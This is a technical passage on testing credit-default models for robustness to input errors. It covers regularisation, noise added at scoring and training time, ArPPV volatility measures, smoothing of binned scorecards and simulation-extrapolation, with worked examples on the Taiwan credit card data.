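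Ribeiro and colleagues studied an opponent whose changes are limited separately for each row, as in the logistic example. The error to minimise becomes (1/n) Σ (|y − xᵀβ| + ε‖β‖₁)², so the penalty is stronger when the model fits badly. On a table of 442 diabetes patients and ten inputs, the coefficient path was almost indistinguishable from lasso's. Their proof that the two match exactly assumes inputs distributed symmetrically around zero. Incomes and card balances have long upper tails, so a lender can expect the paths to be similar but not identical.

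*Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008) gives a similar result for classification. It covers a linear classifier whose loss is zero for borrowers well on the correct side of the boundary and rises linearly for the others. If no boundary separates the two classes perfectly, as is nearly always true of default data, adding c‖w‖ to the total loss is equivalent to training against an opponent who can change the inputs by up to c in total across all rows. The opponent can concentrate the whole change on one misclassified borrower, where all of it adds to the loss. Allowing a change of c for each of 30,000 borrowers would permit 30,000 times as much change in total, and Xu and colleagues warn that a penalty sized for that total would be overly conservative. An ordinary penalty therefore gives a model some protection, but not necessarily against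 errors of size c in every application.

### Neural networks

*Weight decay*, a penalty on the squares of all of a neural network's weights, is the counterpart of ridge. In *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018), a small digit-reading network had a test error of 1.2% with a weight decay of 0.1 and 1.6% with 0.0001, and the stronger penalty also made it less vulnerable to adversarial examples. Routine tuning may never try a value as high as 0.1. *A Performance-Driven Benchmark for Feature Selection in Tabular Deep Learning* (Cherepanova, Levin and colleagues, 2023) searched up to 0.001 when tuning its networks. These values are only roughly comparable because training programs apply weight decay differently, but a stress test should go well beyond the usual range.

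A network has no single coefficient for each input, and its separate weights are a poor substitute. In many networks, halving the weights and offsets of the first layer and doubling the weights of the second leaves every prediction the same. The tester should instead track how steeply the output responds to each input. Cherepanova and colleagues penalise such slopes directly, in a method they call Deep Lasso:

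α L + (1 − α) Σⱼ ‖∂L/∂x⁽ʲ⁾‖

L is the training loss, and α sets the balance between loss and penalty. For column j, ∂L/∂x⁽ʲ⁾ contains one slope per borrower, measuring how fast the loss changes as that input changes. The penalty takes the square root of the sum of the squared slopes. The same quantity then ranks the inputs by importance.

In logistic regression with labels of 0 and 1, the slope of the loss with respect to input j for one borrower is (p − y)βⱼ. The penalty on column j is therefore |βⱼ| multiplied by a measure of the model's total error. This is a lasso penalty that weakens as predictions improve, much like the worst-case penalty above. For linear regression, Cherepanova and colleagues proved that the method is exactly lasso if it penalises the slope of the prediction instead of the slope of the loss.

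They tested the method on 12 tables to which they had added unhelpful columns. Some added columns were pure noise, some were equal mixtures of an original column and noise, and some were products of two original columns. Each method chose as many columns as the original table had, and a plain neural network then trained on the chosen columns. When three-quarters of the columns were additions, the average ranks (1 is best) included these:

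| Selection method | Pure noise | Noisy copies | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Lasso | 2.33 | 1.42 | 2.17 |
| XGBoost importance | 2.08 | 2.58 | 5.00 |
| Lasso | 4.33 | 5.00 | 3.67 |
| No selection | 7.41 | 7.58 | 4.92 |

Deep Lasso did best on the noisy copies, which are the closest to a badly recorded loan input. But none of the 12 tables concerns loans, and the ranks measure accuracy on unaltered rows, so this is evidence that the method selects good columns, not that it finds fragile ones. A slope also describes only very small changes, so a network's output may change little with an extra $10 of income and sharply with an extra $2,000.

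### Boosted trees

The predictions of boosted trees change in steps, so their slopes are zero almost everywhere and Deep Lasso has nothing to penalise. For an equivalent test, the tester refits the model with shallower trees, a higher minimum number of borrowers per leaf, or a lower learning rate, which shrinks each tree's contribution. The tester then tracks how much the predictions change when one input changes, rather than tracking coefficients.

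XGBoost also applies a ridge penalty, λ, to the number in each leaf. Suppose the model starts from a default rate of 20%, and 6 of the 10 borrowers in a leaf defaulted where 2 would be expected. Before scaling by the learning rate, the leaf adds (6 − 2)/(10 × 0.2 × 0.8 + λ) to z, the score that the model converts into a probability. This equals 2.5 with no penalty and 0.34 at λ = 10. For a leaf with 600 defaults among 1,000 borrowers, the same penalty reduces it only from 2.5 to 2.35. A stronger leaf penalty therefore mainly tests for reliance on small groups, and would do little about a fragile input that affects thousands of borrowers.

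Limiting tree depth doesn't necessarily remove a fragile combination either. Even trees with a single split can add up to a score that rises with one bill and falls with the other, which recreates the difference between them. A *monotonicity constraint* can prevent this by forcing the predicted risk to move in only one direction as an input rises. If the predicted risk may only fall as either bill rises, the model can't raise it because the latest bill has risen, so it also loses any true information that the growth in debt contained.

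Hall (2019) applied such constraints to all 23 inputs of the Taiwan data. The resulting XGBoost model had an AUC of 0.793 on its training clients and 0.781 on held-back ones, although the second figure slightly overstates performance because Hall also used the held-back clients to decide when to stop training. Hall took the direction of each constraint from the sign of the input's correlation with default. This is reasonable for the September repayment status, which has a correlation of 0.325, but the correlations for the six bills lie between −0.020 and −0.005. With 30,000 clients, chance alone produces correlations of around 0.006 in either direction, so the sign for the April bill may well be due to chance. A lender would do better to choose the direction from its knowledge of borrowers, and to leave an input unconstrained if it has no firm view.

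The constraints also fix only the direction of a response, not its size. Hall set the September repayment status to the same value for every held-out client and averaged the predictions. The average was 0.176 at code 0, 0.261 for one month's delay and 0.557 for two months or more. A one-month recording error can therefore move a prediction by about 30 percentage points. A missing status gave 0.165, lower than the 0.175 for "paid duly".

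Hall suspects that the model overemphasises this input and suggests regularisation as one remedy. The evidence is that log-loss for clients who repaid rises from 0.17 to 0.81 when their status changes from code 0 to two months late. But any model that uses late payments properly would do worse on this test, which changes the clients' status but not their outcome. Refitting the model with stronger penalties would be more informative. Hall's suspicion would have better support if a refitted model had a much smaller step between these two statuses and still ranked and priced held-out clients as well as the original.

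### When a shrinking coefficient misleads

Lasso's choice between near-duplicates can be close to arbitrary. Suppose the two bills above matter equally, but chance variation gives unpenalised coefficients of 1.2 for the later bill and −0.2 for the earlier one in one sample of borrowers, with the values swapped in another. At λ = 0.1, lasso shrinks the 1.2 to 0.95 and sets the −0.2 to 0, so it drops the earlier bill in the first sample and the later bill in the second. A tester who saw only one sample would conclude that the bill dropped there was dispensable. Ridge keeps both bills, with coefficients of 0.54 for the later and 0.41 for the earlier in the first sample, and the reverse in the second.

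Xu and colleagues constructed an extreme case, a table in which every column has an exact copy except in one row. They proved that removing that row can switch lasso from one set of copies to the other, and that the prediction for the missing row can then be as bad as lasso's predictions ever get. Ridge doesn't have this problem, because any one row's influence on it shrinks as the table grows. A zero coefficient from lasso is therefore little evidence against an input unless it recurs in refits on resampled borrowers.

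Shrinkage also depends on the units. In the invented scorecard from the start, the coefficient on income was −0.15 per $10,000. Per dollar it is −0.000015, which a penalty would hardly shrink, so income would look exceptionally sturdy. Standardising the columns removes this effect, but an outlier can then distort the penalty. If the debt-to-income ratios in the Lending Club data had a standard deviation of 8, apart from one entry of 9,999 among the 396,030 loans, that entry would raise the standard deviation to about 18. Each point of debt-to-income would then be a smaller standardised change and need a larger coefficient for the same effect, which would make the ridge penalty on it about five times as heavy. Xu and colleagues point out that rescaling columns to equal variance assumes that each column's errors are proportional to its spread. There is little reason to believe this about loan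 data.

The same assumption penalises reliable inputs that are only weakly correlated with default. Suppose 1% of applicants have a bankruptcy on the court register, and 60% of them default, compared with 20% of everyone else. Because the flag is rare, its correlation with default is only about 0.10. Stated income has a correlation of 0.20, but applicants can overstate it by half a standard deviation. As λ rises, a lasso that considers each input on its own drops the bankruptcy flag first, even though it is much harder to falsify than stated income. The separate limits for each input in the theorem of Xu and colleagues can correct this. With a limit of 0.50 for income and 0.01 for the flag, the weighted penalty drops income and keeps the flag. The lender has to set those limits from payslip checks or audits of its records, because the coefficient path doesn't show how wrong each column is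 likely to be.

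## What does noise added to a finished model's inputs reveal?

Strengthening a penalty produces a new model, so a lender learns little from it about how stable its present model is. To test the present model, the lender can make small random changes to the inputs, called *scoring-time noise*, without retraining the model, and measure how far the predictions move. The tester needs only predictions from the model, so the method works on boosted trees, neural networks and models whose supplier keeps the workings secret.

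Prakash and colleagues, who work in model risk management at the American bank Wells Fargo, set out a full procedure. The tester makes K noisy copies of each borrower's row, scores every copy and compares the results with the original prediction. If p̂ᵢ is the prediction for borrower i and p̂ᵢₖ is the prediction for copy k, the typical movement for that borrower is

rPPVᵢ = √[ (1/K) Σₖ (p̂ᵢₖ − p̂ᵢ)² ]

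The letters stand for root perturbed prediction volatility. Averaging over all n borrowers gives the ArPPV:

ArPPV = (1/n) Σᵢ rPPVᵢ

When K is 4, the applicant with a predicted probability of 0.192 has four noisy copies. If the model predicts 0.185, 0.201, 0.196 and 0.180 for them, the differences from 0.192 are −0.007, 0.009, 0.004 and −0.012, and her rPPV is 0.0085. If a second applicant has an rPPV of 0.0015, the ArPPV for the two is 0.005.

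The formula for ArPPV doesn't use the label, so a lender can run the test on this month's applicants without waiting to see who repays. But a model that gave everyone the same probability would get a perfect score of zero, so ArPPV means little without a measure of accuracy. It also has no upper limit, so Prakash and colleagues recommend it for comparing models rather than judging one alone.

### Choosing the noise

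The noise on input j is ε × b × σⱼ, where σⱼ is the column's standard deviation, b is the perturbation budget and ε is a fresh draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one. In the Taiwan data, the September bill has a standard deviation of NT$73,636, according to a notebook by Hall (2020). A 5% budget therefore changes the bill by up to NT$3,682 in about two-thirds of the copies, and by up to three times as much in nearly all of them.

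The tester also has to choose between independent and correlated noise. *Independent* noise is drawn separately for each column. *Correlated* noise has the same correlations as the columns themselves, so if one month's bill goes up in a copy, the neighbouring months' bills usually go up too. Prakash and colleagues prefer correlated noise because it keeps the copies looking like real clients.

Correlated noise is more realistic, but it can hide a fragile combination of inputs. In the earlier two-bill example, the unpenalised model had coefficients of +5 and −4 on bills with a correlation of 0.99. Independent noise of 0.1 standard deviations moves its prediction by 0.640, or about $64. Correlated noise of the same size moves it by only 0.1 × √(25 + 16 − 2 × 0.99 × 20) = 0.118, or about $12, because the noise shifts both bills by nearly the same amount and the opposing coefficients mostly cancel.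 If both coefficients were +0.5, correlated noise would move the prediction more than independent noise, by 0.100 compared with 0.071. Running both tests is useful because a model whose predictions move more under independent noise probably relies on differences between similar inputs.

Setting noise at a fixed share of each column's standard deviation suits some columns badly. Of the 30,000 clients, 5,396 paid nothing in August, and the standard deviation of that column is NT$23,041, so a 5% budget means noise of NT$1,152. Prakash and colleagues reset impossible values to the nearest value in the data, so half the copies of a client who paid nothing stay at zero, while the other half show a payment of about NT$920 on average. This change is not small if the model treats clients who pay something differently from those who pay nothing.

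*Adaptive* noise reduces the problem. The tester sorts each column into bins with equal numbers of clients, measures the spread s of the values in each bin, and smooths these figures across neighbouring bins. The noise for a client in that bin then uses

σ̃ = σ × s / min(s_max, σ)

where s_max is the largest spread in any bin. Suppose a crowded bin of September bills has a spread of NT$2,000 and the top bin has one of NT$90,000. A 5% budget now means noise of NT$100 for clients in the crowded bin and NT$4,500 for those at the top.

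Whole-number inputs need rounding after the noise is added, since a prediction for someone aged 35.4 is of no interest. A value therefore changes only if the noise is at least 0.5. Age has a standard deviation of 9.2 years, so a 5% budget changes it in about 28% of copies and a 2% budget in fewer than 1%. The April repayment status has a standard deviation of roughly 1.2 among most of the test clients, so at 5% it would practically never change. Prakash and colleagues therefore enlarged the noise on whole-number inputs. That was sensible, but "5%" now understates the noise added to the repayment statuses, which are among the most important inputs in the table.

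### A distance between categories

Marital status and education have no standard deviation, so Prakash and colleagues define a *pseudo-distance* between two categories as the difference between their default rates divided by the largest such difference in the column. In the Taiwan data, the default rate is 19.7% for clients with a graduate degree, 23.5% for those with a university degree, 25.6% for those who finished high school and 7.7% for "others". The pseudo-distance is therefore 0.12 between university and high school, and 1 between high school and "others".

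The distance between two clients is the sum of their distances in each categorical column. With three such columns it can be at most 3, so a 20% budget allows changes of up to 0.6 in total. The tester draws K times from the combinations of categories that occur in the training data and lie within this limit. The tester also sets the share of draws to accept, so that some copies stay unchanged. Without this setting, if the only categorical column had two categories, a budget large enough to change it could flip it in every copy.

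The method keeps the average effect of swaps on default modest, but some of the distances it produces are odd. Dividing by the largest difference in each column puts "married" and "single" 0.97 apart, although their default rates differ by only 2.3 percentage points, while a graduate degree and a university degree are only 0.21 apart despite a difference of 3.8 points. A 20% budget therefore never changes a client's sex or turns a married client into a single one, but it moves clients freely among the three main levels of education. Changes of sex become possible only from a budget of about a third. "Married" and "others", which includes divorced clients, are nearly the same category by this measure because they default equally often.

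### The Taiwan results

Prakash and colleagues fitted a linear model, boosted trees (XGBoost) and a neural network to the Taiwan data, then made 100 noisy copies of each test client's record. The table shows their results with a 5% noise budget for the numerical inputs and the categorical inputs unchanged.

| Model | Test AUC | ArPPV, correlated | ArPPV, independent | ArPPV, adaptive and correlated | ArPPV, adaptive and independent |
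|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.745 | 0.422 | 0.378 | 0.118 | 0.107 |
| Boosted trees | 0.778 | 0.521 | 0.456 | 0.159 | 0.152 |
| Neural network | 0.765 | 0.499 | 0.426 | 0.149 | 0.139 |

The ArPPV figures are best used to compare models within a column. If the linear model's 0.422 were a change in probability, small errors would be moving its typical prediction by 42 percentage points and ruining its ranking of clients, which did not happen. By these figures, the boosted trees' predictions moved about 23% more than the linear model's under correlated noise and 21% more under independent noise. Adaptive noise reduced all the figures by about 70% but widened the relative gap to between 35% and 42%.

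Correlated noise changed every model's output more than independent noise did. Prakash and colleagues explain that the models spread the importance of the client's debt, for example, over six similar bills, so moving all six in the same direction has a larger effect than moving each independently. The result suggests that none of the three models relies mainly on differences between similar inputs. It doesn't rule out reliance on one such difference, because the average covers all the numerical inputs at once.

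Adding noise to the categorical inputs as well changed the ranking. With budgets of 5% for numerical inputs and 20% for categorical ones, the network had the highest ArPPV, making it the least stable, followed by the boosted trees and then the linear model. When only the categorical inputs were changed, the network was again the least stable and the boosted trees were the most stable. The network relies more on sex, education and marital status than the other two models do, so changes in these columns affect it more.

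How much this counts against the network depends on whether a lender would use those columns. Hall notes that regulation and good practice can forbid demographic variables in lending models. A network refitted without them might well be as steady as the boosted trees, since the original network was slightly steadier than the trees when only the numerical inputs had noise added.

Prakash and colleagues preferred the boosted trees for several reasons, even though the trees had the highest ArPPV in every column of the table. The trees had the best AUC on both the unaltered data and the noisy copies. Under ordinary noise, their AUC also varied least from one set of copies to the next. When numbers and categories changed together, the trees' ArPPV rose more slowly than the linear model's, and at larger budgets the trees were steadier. The network got worse faster than either.

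This is a reasonable judgement about how much accuracy matters. The linear model's predictions are steadier, but its AUC is 0.033 lower. Some of that steadiness may arise only because a model that separates clients less well usually gives them more similar predictions, which have less room to move. Dividing each ArPPV by the standard deviation of the model's predictions would show how much of the gap in steadiness remains.

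### Measuring lost accuracy instead of movement

*PiML Toolbox for Interpretable Machine Learning Model Development and Diagnostics* (Sudjianto, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a free Python toolbox that applies the same idea and has been adopted by several financial institutions. Robustness is one of several checks it runs on a finished model, alongside accuracy, overfitting and fairness. The test, described on PiML's *Robustness* documentation page, adds independent noise to the inputs, measures the accuracy or AUC on the noisy rows, and repeats this ten times.

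The AUC version largely misses a shift that raises every client's predicted risk at once, while ArPPV detects it. The AUC version has the advantage that a model can't score well on it by ignoring its inputs.

PiML deals with skewed columns by adding noise to a value's rank instead of to the value. In its example, a column contains the values 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 40, 40 and 50. The last 3 has a rank of 0.7. Noise of 0.12 raises the rank to 0.82. The nearest available rank is 0.8, where the value is 40, so the input becomes about 13 times as large. For card balances, rank noise causes small changes where clients' balances are close together and large changes where there are gaps, so a tester should check the resulting changes in dollars.

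For categorical inputs, PiML picks a share of rows at random and redraws each row's category according to how common each category is, regardless of how similar the new category is to the old one. It can also restrict the test to the rows with the largest prediction errors (the worst 30% in its example). On default data, these are mostly defaulters with low predicted risk and repayers with high predicted risk. The AUC for this group is probably well below 0.5 before any noise is added, and noise could improve it, so accuracy on these rows is hard to interpret. Adding noise only to chosen columns is more useful. PiML's worked example on the Taiwan data does this for the three most recent bills.

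Adding noise can expose overfitting that is not visible on unaltered test data. In *Enhancing Robustness of Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees through One-Hot Encoding and Regularization*, Cui, Sudjianto and colleagues (2023) predicted Californian house prices with XGBoost. At a low learning rate, the model could grow more complex without its error on unaltered test rows rising. With 5% noise in the test rows, the error fell at first and then rose as complexity increased, so the most complex models were no longer the best. For one well-tuned model, average squared error rose from 0.154 on unaltered rows to 0.202 with 2% noise and 0.324 with 5%.

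Part of that increase was justified. The inputs include latitude and longitude, and 5% of the spread in latitude across California is several miles, enough to put a house in a different town, so a good model should change its prediction. But the original model was also more sensitive than it needed to be. When Cui and colleagues refitted the numbers in the trees' leaves with a medium-strength ridge penalty, error with 5% noise fell to 0.295, while error on unaltered rows stayed almost the same, at 0.155.

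### Steps and slopes

How a model responds to noise depends partly on how its predictions vary with its inputs. In a linear model, doubling the noise roughly doubles the change in each borrower's prediction. Most neural networks' predictions also change smoothly. A decision tree's predictions change in steps, and *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (2022) points out that most rows' predictions therefore stay the same unless the inputs change enough to reach another step.

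McCoy, Wooten and Peterson (2026), in *Tree-Based Predictive Models for Noisy Input Data*, note that a sum of trees can have sharp breaks but can also follow a smooth curve, because it averages over many weak trees. The tester therefore has to check whether a particular boosted model is smooth in a particular input.

Many traditional scorecards have steps too. The developer divides an input such as income into *bins* and gives each bin a number of points. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives stability as a reason for doing this. That is right for most borrowers, since a change within a bin doesn't affect the score. The same review says that default risk should change gradually with income, but the score jumps at the edge of a bin.

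Poretschkin and Naeven (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, give a realistic example in which a monthly income above 3,000 and up to 5,000 earns −3 points, and one above 5,000 and up to 7,000 earns 0. More points mean lower risk. Suppose that every 20 points double the odds of repayment, and that a borrower who earns 4,960 a month has a predicted probability of default of 0.185, above the lender's cut-off of 0.18. The three extra points for an income above 5,000 would divide her odds of default by 2^(3/20), or 1.11, and lower the probability to 0.170.

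Now suppose her recorded income contains a random error with a standard deviation of 100. It exceeds 5,000 in 34% of copies, and in each of these the lender approves her instead of refusing her. Her rPPV is 0.015 × √0.34 = 0.009. The table compares her with otherwise identical borrowers in the same bin. In the last column, a straight line replaces the step, rising from −3 points at the middle of the lower bin (4,000) to 0 points at the middle of the upper bin (6,000).

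| True monthly income | Copies recorded above 5,000 | rPPV with bins | rPPV with a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,500 | 0% | 0.0000 | 0.0008 |
| 4,800 | 2% | 0.0023 | 0.0008 |
| 4,900 | 16% | 0.0060 | 0.0008 |
| 4,960 | 34% | 0.0089 | 0.0008 |

For borrowers spread evenly between 4,000 and 6,000, the average rPPV (ArPPV) is about 0.0014 with bins and 0.0008 with the line. These averages differ by less than a factor of two, although the rPPV of the borrower at 4,960 is eleven times as high with bins. An average can hide high values for a few borrowers near a bin edge, so the tester also needs the individual rPPVs.

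Lenders can replace the steps with smooth curves. Hoadley (2000) did this for a fraud-detection scorecard in *Liquid Scorecards*, a technical paper from the scoring company Fair Isaac. In the stepped version, the score stayed the same from 35 to 299 days since the last payment, then fell by 0.629 at 300 days. The smooth version separated good from bad accounts 1.7% better than the best stepped version, on the paper's measure.

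An earlier attempt, however, had failed because Hoadley used very simple curves, which missed a rapid change in one input between the values 2 and 10. The change was real, and leaving it out made the scorecard worse.

Tree models can also be smoothed after training. *Improving Random Forests by Smoothing* (2025) blends a forest's prediction at each point with its predictions nearby, much like averaging predictions over noisy copies of a borrower's inputs. The paper leaves boosted trees, the kind most lenders would want to smooth, to future work, because each boosted tree corrects the ones before it.

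### Tracing the movement to an input

Prakash and colleagues wanted to know why their boosted trees moved more than the other models at small budgets. They lowered the budget to 2%, which is NT$1,473 for the September bill, and picked out the 10% of clients with the highest rPPV. They then measured how these clients differed from the rest with the *population stability index* (PSI). For each value or range of an input, the index takes the share of clients in each group and adds up

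(share in group A − share in group B) × ln(share in group A / share in group B)

In the April repayment status, for example, 88% of the high-rPPV clients had code 0, compared with 51% of the rest. The difference between these shares (0.37) times the logarithm of their ratio (0.55) adds 0.20 to the index. The finite terms sum to 0.85. But none of the high-rPPV clients had code 5, while about 0.02% of the rest did (probably one person), which makes the logarithm for that code, and therefore the index, infinite. A tester should merge rare values before calculating the index.

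The September bill had an index of 1.51, the highest finite value for the boosted trees under ordinary noise. A decision tree fitted to predict each client's rPPV also singled out this input. With adaptive noise, the September repayment status ranked first instead. These results only narrow the search, because the six bills are so similar that one can stand in for another. The index was even higher for the linear model, at 2.01, although a linear model has no erratic regions. A high value can simply mark clients whose predictions change easily. For instance, the same shift in a logistic regression's weighted sum changes a probability of 0.5 about five times as much as one of 0.05.

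The researchers next added noise to one input at a time. Noise in the September bill again affected the boosted trees considerably, and much more than the other two models. Prakash and colleagues then drew a *partial dependence plot* by setting the bill to the same value for every client, averaging the predictions, and repeating this across the range of bills. The boosted trees' curve was jagged, while the network's curve had a similar overall shape but was smoother.

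They also counted *monotone violations*. Over a very small range, a prediction should normally keep moving in one direction as an input rises, so a sensible model should have at most one violation near any client. The boosted trees had many for the September bill, and the network had few or none. (The paper defines the count by changes in the second derivative. Taken literally, that measures changes in how the curve bends, and would also penalise a staircase that only goes up.)

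A jagged curve may also explain why the boosted trees looked worst at small budgets while the network's ArPPV rose faster at larger ones. Once the noise is wide enough to span several of the curve's peaks and dips, widening it further adds little to the change in the model's output, whereas on a steady slope the change keeps growing with the noise.

The results for the amount paid in August were more mixed. The boosted trees' curve had one sharp transition, and the clients near it had the highest rPPVs. Many of these clients also had several monotone violations, so Prakash and colleagues attributed the movement to both proper sensitivity and instability. Adaptive noise, which is smaller there, removed most of the violations. The network also had some violations, but with rPPVs below 0.008, they were too small to matter.

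### Justified sensitivity and instability

A prediction may move a lot for a good reason. If a client's rPPV is high but the curve steadily rises or falls, and the lender would expect risk to change there, Prakash and colleagues treat the movement as sensitivity. If the curve goes up and down within a range no wider than an ordinary error, the movement is more likely to be instability. The case for instability is fairly strong for the September bill, because it is hard to see why risk would rise, fall and rise again over NT$1,500 of debt. Prakash and colleagues suggest monotonicity constraints as a possible remedy.

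However, the boosted trees were the most accurate model, so some of the teeth could contain real information. The network, which had the smoother curve, had an AUC 0.013 lower, though the two models differ in many other ways. Refitting the boosted trees with a smoother response to this one input would test whether the teeth were noise, which they were if accuracy on held-back clients stayed the same.

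The method works less well when the curve is not jagged. The scorecard above has a single step at a monthly income of 5,000, in the expected direction, so the method would classify it as sensitivity, even though nobody's ability to repay jumps when their income goes from 4,990 to 5,010. The two-bill model with coefficients of +5 and −4 would also pass, because its response to each bill is a straight line with no violations, although small independent errors in the bills can swamp its prediction.

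A model may be correct when its predicted risk changes direction as an input rises, because some true relationships do the same. For example, clients who use none of their credit limit may be riskier than those who use a little. A partial dependence plot can also hide a model's sensitivity to an input, because the plot shows an average. If a larger bill raises predicted risk for half the clients and lowers it for the other half, the plot may be flat even though every individual prediction changes.

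Random noise also shows how far a prediction typically moves rather than the furthest it could move, since errors in different inputs partly cancel. And because the noise has to be small, it reveals little about the effect of large, discrete events. Hall tested one such event by hand on a boosted model of the Taiwan data. The safest client in the held-back data had a predicted probability of default of 3.8%. Changing only his September repayment status, to two months late, raised it to 58.9%.

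Hall calls such a large change from one input problematic, but its size alone doesn't show that the model is too sensitive to that input. A better check would be to find real clients who had similarly clean records until they fell two months behind, and count how many later defaulted.

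## What changes when a model is retrained on noisy data?

Adding noise to a finished model's inputs shows only how far its predictions move. To test whether a different model could predict defaults without such exact inputs, a tester can add the noise to the training data before fitting. With this *training-time noise*, each past borrower appears in several slightly altered rows with the same label. Patterns that small changes destroy are of little use for predicting those labels, so the refitted model relies more on patterns that survive.

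### Noise as a penalty

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that small training-time noise acts like a penalty on steep responses. Take a model f with one input x and an outcome y, and let the noise ξ have mean zero and variance σ². If the noise is small,

f(x + ξ) ≈ f(x) + ξ f′(x) + ½ ξ² f″(x)

where f′ is the slope of the response and f″ its curvature. Now subtract y, square the result and average over the noise. The terms with a single ξ average to zero and ξ² averages to σ². Ignoring higher powers leaves

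(f(x) − y)² + σ² f′(x)² + σ² (f(x) − y) f″(x)

The last term can be positive or negative for any one borrower. But a flexible enough model fitted by squared error predicts the average outcome of borrowers with the same inputs, so their errors f(x) − y cancel out. Bishop showed that the term therefore vanishes at the best fit, to this order of accuracy. With several inputs and independent noise on each, training minimises

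average squared error + σ² × average of Σⱼ (∂f/∂xⱼ)²

In a linear model, the slope for input j is βⱼ for every borrower and the curvature is zero, so the result is exact, and training on noisy data is equivalent to ridge regression with λ = σ². The λ of 0.1 that nearly removed the difference between the two bills earlier is equivalent to adding noise of √0.1, or about 0.32 standard deviations, to each bill.

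For log-loss, Bishop's penalty is half of σ² times the average of Σⱼ (∂p/∂xⱼ)² / (p(1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability. In logistic regression the slope of p is p(1 − p)βⱼ, so the penalty becomes

½ σ² × average of p(1 − p) × Σ βⱼ²

Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, derive the same formula and note that it favours confident predictions, because p(1 − p) shrinks as the predicted probability p approaches 0 or 1. If a model predicted the average default rate of 22% for every Taiwanese card client, p(1 − p) would be 0.17, and noise of 0.32 standard deviations would act like a ridge penalty of only about 0.009.

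The logistic formula is a good approximation of the true penalty, even when the noise is large. If the noise shifts the weighted sum with a standard deviation of 1, the formula gives a penalty of 0.125 at p = 0.5, where the true value is 0.113. At p = 0.02 it gives 0.0098, and the true value is 0.0121. Wager and colleagues also found that the formula slightly overestimates the penalty near p = 0.5 and underestimates it for very confident predictions.

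The equivalence between training with noise and penalising slopes fails badly for decision trees. Their slopes are zero almost everywhere, so the formula predicts no penalty, although noise can change the prediction for any borrower near a threshold. For neural networks, the terms that Bishop dropped grow quickly with the noise. Rifai, Glorot and colleagues (2011), in *Adding noise to the input of a model*, worked out some of these terms, including a penalty on curvature that grows with σ⁴. They also warn that if a model predicts too high or too low on average, a term that should cancel can reward curvature instead. Still, the equivalence held up in their experiments on handwritten digits. A plain network misclassified 1.82% of test images, compared with 1.33% for one trained with noise and 1.31% for one trained with a direct penalty on slopes.

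All of this assumes that training averages over many draws of the noise. Bishop describes drawing fresh noise each time the network processes a row. *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training* (Dhifallah and Lu, 2021) analyses a simple network with a fixed number of noisy copies per row, and finds that the noise becomes equivalent to a weighted ridge penalty only as the number of copies grows. With few copies, a large enough network can still fit every noisy row perfectly. For a logistic regression with 30,000 clients and a few dozen coefficients, one noisy copy per client comes close to the ridge penalty, because the noise averages out across clients.

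### Noise on one input at a time

For a single standardised input in a linear model, adding noise with variance σ² raises the input's variance from 1 to 1 + σ² but does not change its covariance with the outcome. The best coefficient is therefore the old one divided by 1 + σ². Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 multiplies the coefficient by 1/1.25, or 0.8. Medical statisticians call this shrinkage *regression dilution*. *Reflection on modern methods* gives the general factor as the variance of the true values divided by the variance of the recorded ones.

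When a model has other inputs, the dilution also depends on them. For example, a hypothetical lender predicts how much of a loan a borrower will repay from stated income and average monthly bank deposits, with all three variables standardised. Income has a coefficient of 0.30, and deposits have a coefficient of zero because they add nothing once income is known. The tester adds noise of 0.5 standard deviations to income alone and refits the model. The table shows the result when income and deposits are uncorrelated and when their correlation is 0.9. With exact incomes, the original model explains 9.0% of the variation in repayment in both cases.

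| Correlation | Income coefficient, refitted | Deposits coefficient, refitted | Variation explained with noisy income, original model | Variation explained with noisy income, refitted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.240 | 0 | 6.8% | 7.2% |
| 0.9 | 0.130 | 0.153 | 6.8% | 8.0% |

If the inputs are uncorrelated, income's coefficient falls by a fifth, as expected, and refitting recovers little of the lost accuracy. If deposits can substitute for income, refitting shifts much of the weight to deposits and recovers more than half the loss. Income's coefficient then falls to 43% of its old value rather than 80%, because the size of the fall depends on the variance in income that deposits don't already explain. *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* uses the same adjustment to correct coefficients in models with several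 inputs.

A lender can test each input in turn by adding noise to it and retraining the model. If the weight moves to a substitute and accuracy holds, the lender should check whether the substitute is more reliable. Deposits taken from bank statements, for example, are harder to misstate than income on a form, so the lender might prefer them. A postcode would be a worse substitute for income. If accuracy falls and no other coefficient grows, the input contains information that the other inputs lack. It is fragile only if real errors are about as large as the added noise.

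A larger coefficient after retraining does not necessarily mean that an input matters more. Deposits gained a coefficient of 0.153 without becoming any more relevant to repayment. Results like this are one reason that *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* rejects the common belief that measurement error always shrinks estimated effects. For boosted trees, which have no coefficients, the tester compares how the predictions respond to each input before and after the refit.

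### Working back to an exact input

The incomes in a lender's table already contain errors, so the model's coefficient for income is diluted. *Simulation-extrapolation*, or SIMEX, estimates what the coefficient would have been without those errors. The analyst adds more and more noise, refits the model each time, plots the estimates against the amount of added noise, and extends the curve backwards to the point where there would be no error (Stefanski and Cook, 1993, *Simulation-Extrapolation*).

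Suppose the true coefficient is 0.30 and the error in recorded income has a quarter of the variance of true income. The lender's model then estimates a diluted coefficient of 0.24. Retraining with added noise of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 times the error variance lowers the estimate to 0.218, 0.200, 0.185 and 0.171. Removing all the error corresponds to −1 on this scale, where a quadratic curve fitted to the five estimates gives 0.291, slightly below the true 0.30. Stefanski and Cook note that quadratic curves tend to correct too little because the true curve bends more sharply as it approaches −1.

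The analyst needs to know the error variance, and *Does Timing Matter?* identifies this as a main limitation of a method that otherwise works with almost any model. A lender that assumed a variance of 0.10 instead of 0.25 would recover a coefficient of only about 0.26, even with a perfect curve. The lender could estimate the variance by checking payslips for a sample of applicants. The standard method also assumes that errors average zero and have no separate link with default. Both assumptions probably fail when applicants overstate their incomes.

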